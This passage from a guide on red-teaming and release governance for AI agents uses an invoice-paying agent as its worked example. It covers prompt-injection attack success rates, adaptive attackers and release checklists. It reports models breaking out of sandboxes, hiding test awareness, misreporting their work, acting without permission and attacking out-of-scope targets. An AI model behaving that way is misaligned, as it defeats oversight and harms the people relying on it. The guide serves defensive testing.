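| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | None | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

With auto mode, none of the 720 attack attempts against each Claude model succeeded. If all 720 were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the attempts consist of 72 scenarios run ten times each, with the same task and the same attack every time. If an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, the other nine runs add almost no information, and the test amounts to 72 trials with an upper bound of about 4 per cent. The defensible bound lies between the two, and only the results of the individual runs could narrow the range. Testing three models doesn't help much, since all of them faced the same 72 scenarios.

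The test provides little evidence of how much auto mode contributed. An average success rate of 0.09 per cent is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the Claude models already resisted nearly every attack without auto mode. The drop from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent in Codex is much clearer evidence that an automated reviewer can help.

The attacks were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adjusted them for the models under test. The tests used Trajectory Labs' own browser tools, which lacked the safeguards in either company's browser extension. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI updated its reviewer the week before publication, which could change the comparison.

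The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports a very different result for an attack designed for auto mode. Security researcher Johann Rehberger tried three variants of the attack on Opus 5 in auto mode, five times each, and succeeded in 60 to 80 per cent of attempts. He called the results representative of a motivated attacker but not comprehensive. He paraphrased Anthropic's reply as saying that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee".

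The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs estimated how often a fixed set of attacks works, while Rehberger showed that at least one attack outside that set works often. A company that read only the first result might have inferred, without statistical support, that every attack succeeds less than 4 per cent of the time.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is text that somebody wrote or selected before testing the system. An adaptive attacker observes how the system responds and revises the text. Real fraudsters can adapt at least somewhat, because they can see whether a payment arrived.

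*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences. According to Kurakin and colleagues' summary, adaptive attacks raised success rates from nearly zero to over 90 per cent. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that most new defences were still tested only against a benchmark's fixed attacks. Its own inexpensive adaptive test had some success against four of five defences that had held fixed attacks near zero. The exception, Progent, enforces its rules outside the model. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a handmade adaptive attack on Progent did no better than a standard one.

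Chen and colleagues measured the gap with attacks found on real websites. They gave each of seven agents 1,024 tasks. For each task, they tried the original attack first and revised its text after each failure, making up to 64 attempts. The table shows four of the seven agents and the percentage of tasks in which an attack succeeded against each.

| Model | Original attack | After revision | Revised, goal is a false answer | Revised, goal is a changed record or other action |
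|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

GPT-5.5 resisted the original attacks better than Sonnet 5 but did worse in the adaptive test, so a buyer who compared only the original attacks would have missed the reversal. Repetition alone cannot explain GPT-5.5's result, because repeating an attack with a 0.5 per cent chance of success 64 times would succeed in at most 27 per cent of tasks. The revisions must therefore have improved the attacks. The last column matters most for the invoice agent, whose main risk is an unauthorised payment.

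*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, reports a smaller rise in attack success across 21 scenarios, from 0–1 per cent on the first attempt to 8.3–19.0 per cent after 15 rounds. Repetition could account for much of this, since 15 independent attempts with a 1 per cent chance each have a 14 per cent chance of at least one success. The results for single scenarios are more useful to a reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar averages, 8.3 and 11.1 per cent, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60 per cent of the time against Opus and 7 per cent against GPT-5.4. Even with the small samples, the 95 per cent intervals (36–80 and 1–30 per cent) do not overlap. If that scenario resembled the company's own task, the average would be the wrong number to use.

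Kurakin and colleagues built the most capable attacker so far in this line of work. It runs 16 copies of a model in eight teams, which share notes and a list of their best attempts. Together the teams may query the target 320 times per scenario. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, the success rates were as follows:

| Target | Scenarios broken within 150 queries | Within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
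| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Three weaker Gemini models, attacking in the same way, broke none of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. A tester with only those attackers would have calculated an upper bound of 3 per cent on the attack success rate. The stronger attacker broke 13 per cent of the scenarios with the same number of queries. The tester's calculation would have been correct, but the bound applied only to attackers as capable as those tested.

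Attackers can also learn from one scenario to the next. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker broke 66 per cent of scenarios within 150 queries using a fixed collection of strategies. When it started with an empty collection and added each new success, it broke 95 per cent.

An adaptive test that finds nothing may only show that the search was poor. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a way to train models against prompt injection, reports trying to run a published adaptive attack. In most configurations, no attempt earned any reward, so the attacking program had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* therefore does not count those runs as evidence of robustness. A tester can check for this problem by first running the attack on a copy of the agent with its defences switched off. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended agent is not evidence that the defences work.

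### Figures from system cards

Results on prompt injection tests have improved quickly. In a Gray Swan test that allows 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports these figures from the July system card, the developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, states that the newer model did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every prompt injection evaluation it reports, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production.

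Google's figures have improved too. In March, Dziemian reported that human attackers in Gray Swan's competition had found weaknesses in all 13 models they tried. By autumn, according to Kurakin and colleagues, replayed attacks from the competition worked less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their own attacker's results against Gemini 4 Argon show that replaying old attacks is a poor test of how well a model resists new ones. System cards are still useful for choosing between models and for noticing when an update makes a model worse. They cannot provide the attack success rate for the invoice agent, which has different tools and reads different documents.

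Test results for newer models are harder to interpret because the models can detect that they are being tested. Output from Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 included suspicions of being in a test more often than output from other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026)). In more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent, down from 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Some of that drop could be because the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test.

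Nobody has published an estimate of how large this effect is. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that, in Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to an actual choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. The card gives little information about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. The invoice company can make its test copy look like production by using ordinary supplier names and putting old correspondence in the mailbox. Tests of the payment service do not have this problem, because its code does not suspect a test and act differently.

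### False refusals and lost work

An agent that refuses every invoice is perfectly secure against fraudulent ones. Any attack success rate therefore needs a companion figure for ordinary work.

To measure how often models raise false alarms, Chen and colleagues removed only the attack from each page. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general model overall, still flagged about 14 to 15 per cent of the harmless pages. A detector with that rate would give the company's clerks about 140 false alarms a month on 1,000 legitimate invoices. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4 to 5 per cent of harmless pages but missed more attacks. A small detector trained on the benchmark's own pages flagged 1.4 to 7.4 per cent, depending on the page's format, and was more accurate than any of the general models.

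Too few harmless cases can make false refusals look rarer than they are. *CodeIPI*, a benchmark for coding agents, reports no false alarms, but it has only 10 harmless cases alongside 35 attacks. By the same formula as before, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. The invoice company has years of past invoices and can test several hundred, including unusual ones. Some should come from a supplier who really has changed banks, because a check that blocks fraud may block that supplier too.

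### Inside and outside testers

The company's own testers know the system, can read its logs and can repeat a test after every change. They may also publish unflattering results, as Kurakin and colleagues did about their employer's models. But people tend to test for the failures they had in mind when they built the controls.

Outside testers bring different ideas. Jain and colleagues found a similar benefit when models were the attackers. The pooled successes of three models included up to 2.4 times as many distinct attacks as the best model found alone. This is a reason for the invoice company to use more than one attacker, whether in-house or external.

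Anthropic's work with the safety company Apollo Research shows how to check a repair. Apollo gave Anthropic attacks that auto mode had missed, and Anthropic used them to improve the reviewer. Apollo then retested auto mode with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those it had missed before the change, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent, but that figure includes attacks Anthropic had worked from, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence. The invoice company should likewise keep some scenarios away from its developers, and replace them once the developers have seen the results.

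Red-team tests vary in how independent they are of the company being tested. Trajectory Labs kept its scenarios hidden from Anthropic, but Anthropic paid for the test and announced the result. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but asked for more independent confirmation of the injection result.

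An outsider's figure may also differ because it measures something else. Anthropic reported a 17 per cent miss rate for auto mode in real use, while *Measuring the Permission Gate* reported a higher rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Both figures can be right, and a company whose staff give vague instructions should pay more attention to the second. When the invoice company hires testers, it should let them choose the attacks and agree beforehand that every result goes into the file.

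### The inventive attacker

No finite set of attacks can bound what an inventive person will think of next. Every upper bound above applies only to attacks like those in the test, and an attacker can use a different kind. Rehberger, for example, needed only one idea that was not among the 72 scenarios.

Red-teaming is still useful. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and a rising rate of fraudulent proposals from one release to the next shows that something has become worse. The objection applies mainly to relying on a low attack success rate as the only protection for something valuable. Where ordinary code can enforce a limit, the company can base its security argument on that code and use the red team to look for ways around the limit.

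For the invoice agent, the company could divide the work like this.

| Part of the test | Amount | What fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent straight to the payment service | One for every rule and every known way around it | Any forbidden payment |
| Fixed attacks on the whole system | 300 different scenarios, run once each | Any forbidden payment, or more fraudulent proposals than a limit set beforehand |
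| Adaptive attack by outside testers | 200 attempts for each goal, with knowledge of the rules | Any forbidden payment |
| Delayed attacks through memory | 30 scenarios, each over several tasks | Any planted bank change in the memory store |
| Ordinary work | 500 past invoices | More errors or false refusals than accounts payable has agreed to |

The system fails the test if it makes even one forbidden payment, whatever percentage of attacks succeed, because that payment reveals a route that code should have blocked and an attacker could reuse. Thirty delayed attacks are too few to estimate a useful success rate, since even if none succeeded, the upper bound would be about 10 per cent. They may still be enough to show that a memory store accepts entries it should reject.

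The measured rate matters more where no rule can prevent the failure, as with emails to suppliers that might promise a new contract. Even if 299 varied attempts to provoke such a promise all failed, the true success rate could still be close to 1 per cent, so a person would still need to approve these emails.

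## What goes into the release decision, and when does it lapse?

The company combines the results of the attack tests and the earlier tests in a single release checklist, and a named manager then decides what the agent may do in production. A real checklist would have names instead of job titles in the last column.

| Criterion | Required evidence | Result that blocks release | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
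| Boundaries: the register lists every connection, and the system refuses all others | The register, with a dated result for each entry; the log of the undeclared-connection test | An undeclared address or tool works, or an entry has no result | Lead developer |
| Model output: ordinary code checks every call before it runs | Requests sent straight to each enforcement point, the replies, and the ledger before and after | A forbidden call runs, or a correct one fails | Payment service manager |
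| Peer agents: a message from another agent adds no authority and is never the only proof of delivery | Results for forged, false, replayed and looping messages | Any of these messages leads to a payment | Head of accounts payable |
| Identity and credentials: the agent has its own identity, and the model can read no secret | Planted-secret search, stolen-token test, measured revocation times | The planted key turns up, a stolen token works, or revocation takes too long | Identity manager |
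| Protocol conformance: MCP clients and servers enforce the token and header rules | Results of the conformance tests, with protocol versions | A server accepts a missing or wrong token, or a header that differs from the body | Supplier data manager |
| Tool digests: only reviewed versions start | The tool registry; start-up tests with altered tools | An altered or withdrawn version starts | Each tool's owner |
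| Approvals: the payment matches what the person approved | Tests that change one field at a time, repeat a request or revoke an approval | A changed payment goes through, or one approval pays twice | Payment service manager |
| Audit: an outsider can establish what happened from the logs | The reconstruction test's sealed list and the auditor's answers | A wrong answer or an unreported gap | Security operations manager |
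| Attack tests: attacks cause no forbidden effect | A full statement of the test, and the results of every run | Any forbidden effect, or more fraudulent proposals or false refusals than the limit | Head of security testing |

The company should finalize the third column, including its numerical limits, before anyone runs a test, because a team that has just counted 12 fraudulent proposals can usually find a reason to accept that number.

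A blocking result stops every effect that depends on the failed control, but not necessarily the whole agent. For example, if the approval tests fail, the agent is not allowed to make payments that need approval, but it can still read invoices.

### Three tiers

An agent that pays invoices needs stricter tests than one that only tells clerks which invoices are overdue. The company can scale its requirements to the damage an agent could do, as in the following example.

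| | Read-only | Reversible changes | Irreversible or external effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Lists overdue invoices | Files invoices under categories that a clerk can change | Pays suppliers or emails them |
| Proof that the agent belongs here | Its accounts cannot write, and it can send data only to its user and the model provider | A tester has undone every kind of change | None, because this is the default |
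| Attack tests | Search for planted records under 20 pretexts | 59 different scenarios, for an upper bound of about 5 per cent | 300 different scenarios, and 200 adaptive attempts for each goal |
| Approvals | None | For bulk changes | Bound approvals wherever code cannot decide |
| Who signs | The agent's owner | The owner and a security reviewer | Both, and the manager whose budget would bear the loss |
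| Longest acceptance | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |

Every agent starts in the top tier, and its team has to prove that it belongs in a lower one. An agent that can read records but not change them stays in the top tier if it can send data outside the company, because nobody can undo the disclosure of bank account details.

Anthropic's guide for security managers, *Zero risk isn't the job*, scales scrutiny in a similar way. Anthropic's reviewers ask what untrusted content an agent reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, and how large the blast radius is. If an attacker could not have written anything the agent reads, Anthropic rates the agent-specific risk near zero and advises moving quickly. That is reasonable for prompt injection but less convincing for an agent that can spend money, since the agent that tried to renew a subscription did so without any attacker.

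Nobody may waive the criteria on boundaries, model output, identity and credentials, or audit in any tier. The first three determine an agent's tier. For example, an agent is not read-only if only the model's instructions keep it from writing to a database. Without the audit criterion, the company could not find out later whether an agent had exceeded its limits. The company must also be able to stop any agent.

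The other criteria may be narrower or unnecessary for some agents. An agent without peers needs no peer-agent tests, and one that doesn't use MCP needs no MCP conformance tests.

### Exceptions

Suppose the firm that wrote the supplier lookup decides to host it, so the company can no longer compute a digest of the code. The digest criterion fails, but the company may still want to use the tool. It can grant an exception if the record contains three things:

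- The owner is a named person who would answer for the loss. This should not be the project manager whose deadline depends on the exception.
- The compensating control limits the same harm by other means and has passed its own test. Here, the payment service reads bank accounts from the company's own database, and the lookup receives only a supplier's name.
- The expiry date is in the tool registry as well as in the record, so the tool stops working on that date unless somebody renews the exception.

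Renewing an exception should require a more senior signature than the original approval did. Otherwise a three-month exception can last for years, with a different person renewing it each time.

### The release record for the invoice agent

The release record is the dated file of criteria, evidence, exceptions and signatures that a release is based on. For the invoice agent, it might contain the following.

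| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and system | 30 November 2026; harness release 31, rule set 12, four tool digests, model name and settings, hash of the company's instructions |
| Tier requested | Irreversible or external effects |
| Boundaries | Passed; the last outstanding test, of the memory store, ran on 24 November |
| Model output | Passed; five forbidden requests refused, one correct request paid |
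| Peer agents | **Failed**; a false "delivered" from the test procurement agent led to a payment |
| Identity and credentials | Passed; longest revocation delay 3 seconds, limit 10 |
| Protocol conformance | Passed |
| Tool digests | Passed |
| Approvals | Passed |
| Audit | Passed; 20 of 20 cases correct |
| Attack tests | Passed; 4 fraudulent proposals from 300 scenarios, limit 10; no forbidden payments |
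| Exceptions | None; one request refused |
| Decision | **Release with payments disabled** |
| Remaining harm | A clerk may rely on a misleading summary; the model provider receives invoice text |
| Lapses | 30 May 2027, or earlier if a listed event occurs |
| Signatures | The agent's owner, the security reviewer and the finance director |

The head of accounts payable had asked for an exception, with the daily limit of 20,000 euros as the compensating control. The payment service needs ten working days of development before it can check the warehouse's delivery records. In that time, false delivery reports could lead to 200,000 euros of payments for goods that had not arrived. Honest suppliers would deliver late or return the money, but a dishonest one might do neither. Clerks can make the payments themselves for two weeks at little cost, so the finance director refused.

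"Payments disabled" must mean that code refuses payments. The company suspends the payment tool in the registry, and the authorisation server issues no payment tokens to the agent. The tester then repeats the six direct requests with the agent's identity, and this time the service must refuse all six, including the correct one.

The agent can still read invoices, match them to orders and prepare payments, which puts it in the middle tier for now. A clerk checks the warehouse record before paying. Once the payment service can make that check, the tester repeats the false-delivery test and the six direct requests, and the same three people decide whether to enable payments.

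### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release stopped by tests

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the original Wall Street Journal story, reports that the company had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more prone to pushing ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

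The model was better than its predecessors at persisting with difficult tasks. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". As should happen with a blocking criterion, the model's improved persistence did not exempt it from the requirement to stay within scope.

Outsiders therefore know the two areas, the direction of the change and the outcome. The public accounts contain no scores, pass mark or number of test runs. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not identify the two evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers an earlier model and has sections on respecting warnings, deception in coding and a broken search tool, so the failed tests may have been similar.

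The decision procedure is only partly public. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards for highly capable models, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. None of the reports shows whether GPT-6.1 Astra went through that procedure.

The Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, Jain then said that OpenAI would look for the root cause and keep the same base model for later versions, which fits both descriptions. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had held the model back. It also described new requirements,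 such as safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), and acknowledged that these requirements slow releases.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This tendency resembles one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Because OpenAI has not published a threshold, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new model's fault was milder or the standard had changed.

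The invoice company can avoid this doubt by writing down two limits, one relative and one absolute. A new version fails if it does clearly worse than the accepted one or if it exceeds a fixed number of fraudulent proposals. With only the relative limit, a poor first version would set a low standard for all its successors.

### Events that end an acceptance

An acceptance covers the configuration in the release record. When part of that configuration changes, the company has to repeat the tests that depended on that part.

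| Event | Tests that reopen |
|---|---|
| New model, or an update under the same name | Attack tests, ordinary invoices, delayed attacks through memory |
| Changed instructions to the model | Fixed attacks, ordinary invoices |
| New tool digest | Start-up tests, direct requests to that tool, combinations with other tools; conformance tests for an MCP server |
| Wider credential scope | Identity tests, direct requests at the new limits |
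| New peer agent, or an old one with new access | Peer-agent tests, the register entry for that boundary |
| New destination | Undeclared-connection test, search for planted records |
| More autonomy, such as a higher limit or fewer approvals | All nine criteria, the choice of tier and the drills |

The direct tests of the payment service don't have to be repeated when the model changes, because they don't involve the model. A company that relies on code to enforce its limits therefore has less to retest when it changes models.

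The attack tests do have to run again, because models from one developer can differ greatly. In simulated cybersecurity tasks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on third parties outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra's rate fell substantially when the researchers told it that anything not listed was out of scope, so changing the instructions can matter too. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that OpenAI's standard safeguards were off and that the model may have recognised the simulation. The rates therefore don't predict what the invoice agent would do, but the difference between the models is a good reason not to carry over the agent's old result.

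A model can change without changing its name, so an earlier test result may no longer apply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) documents an October update to two models that kept their names, and it includes new sections on prompt injection and deception. The company should request a dated version of the model if the provider offers one. If not, the team can run 50 past invoices and 50 old attacks every night and investigate any clear change in the results.

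People forget to report changes, so the harness should compare its configuration with the release record each time it starts. If the two differ, the harness starts without the payment tool. The purchasing department still has to report any new access its own agent gets.

### Staged rollout

Tests on past invoices may miss problems that appear in live work. The company can therefore widen the agent's authority in stages.

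1. For four weeks, the agent processes copies of live invoices while clerks pay the originals. The team compares the results.
2. The agent prepares payments, and clerks make them. The November decision permits this stage.
3. The agent pays up to 500 euros per invoice and 2,000 euros a day, only to accounts the company has paid before.
4. The agent works at its full limits of 5,000 euros per invoice and 20,000 euros a day.

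Each step needs a decision based on results, such as 300 prepared payments without a serious error. OpenAI recommends such a decision before any increase in an agent's reach. The team should document credible failures and abuses, what can influence the agent's decisions, and which actions need approval. A pilot without incidents is weak evidence that the agent can withstand attacks, since a fraudster may not have sent anything yet.

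### Drills before the agent can pay

Earlier tests showed that the stop and revocation mechanisms work. A drill checks whether the person on duty can use them at three in the morning with only the written instructions. OpenAI advises holding drills before granting broad autonomy, including one for a compromised capability and one for an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The invoice company could run four drills on its test copy.

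| Drill | What the responder sees | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a task | An alert that the agent has tried to send supplier data to an unknown address | The right task stops within five minutes, and other tasks continue |
| Revoke its authority | A process from the stopped task is still running | The payment service refuses its next request |
| Disable a tool | The supplier lookup returns false accounts | No running copy can call the lookup, and invoices go to clerks |
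| Recover | One wrong test payment has gone through, and the agent's memory contains a false note | The responder asks the test bank to return the money, corrects the ledger and removes the note; a named person approves the restart |

For the last drill, the company has to decide in advance what conditions must hold for the agent to resume. Otherwise, whoever is under the most pressure to clear the backlog will make that decision.

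OpenAI has measured how quickly it can stop its own research systems. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that its Control Room prevents further model output at most 35 seconds after an instruction to stop, and denies all requests if the service itself fails. A cache causes the delay, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. The second drill is still necessary with a stop this fast, because a payment token can remain valid after the system stops.

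Detection usually takes longer than stopping. In a September incident, OpenAI's monitors flagged within 15 minutes a model that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If the invoice agent made one wrong payment of 5,000 euros a minute, it could send 90,000 euros in those 18 minutes. The daily limit would stop it at 20,000 euros, which would prevent much more loss than stopping the agent a few seconds sooner.

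### Paperwork and ungoverned agents

A team under pressure may pass all nine criteria on paper by using tests that are too easy or copying last year's results into this year's record. The reviewer can make this harder by choosing two criteria on the day of the decision, switching off the relevant control for each in the test copy, and watching the team repeat the tests. If a test still passes with its control off, it wasn't testing that control. This check takes perhaps half a day. It can't reveal dangers that no criterion covers, so the outside attackers should be free to ignore the checklist.

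A demanding review can also lead people to bypass it. If accounts payable waits three months for a decision, a clerk may start pasting invoices into a personal chatbot account, where the company has no logs and can't set limits. To avoid this, OpenAI recommends starting with a clearly defined purpose and narrow access, then expanding as evidence accumulates. When a control blocks a task, OpenAI wants the operator to know which boundary caused the block and what evidence would justify an exception. OpenAI gives no figures on how often strict controls push users elsewhere, and it has a commercial interest in companies adopting agents, but its advice takes little effort to follow.

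Clear criteria may speed up decisions. OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) describes promising pilots that stall because nobody can answer "Is this safe to deploy?" A team that knows in advance which results would block release can at least work to avoid them.

The invoice company should measure how long release decisions take in each tier and how many unregistered agents appear in network logs and expense claims. If read-only agents wait more than a few days, or the number of unregistered agents grows, the lower tiers' requirements are probably too strict. There is less reason to relax the top tier's requirements, because the payment service rejects unregistered agents. A clerk could get around that only by giving an agent a password, and a shorter checklist would not protect the money in that case either.
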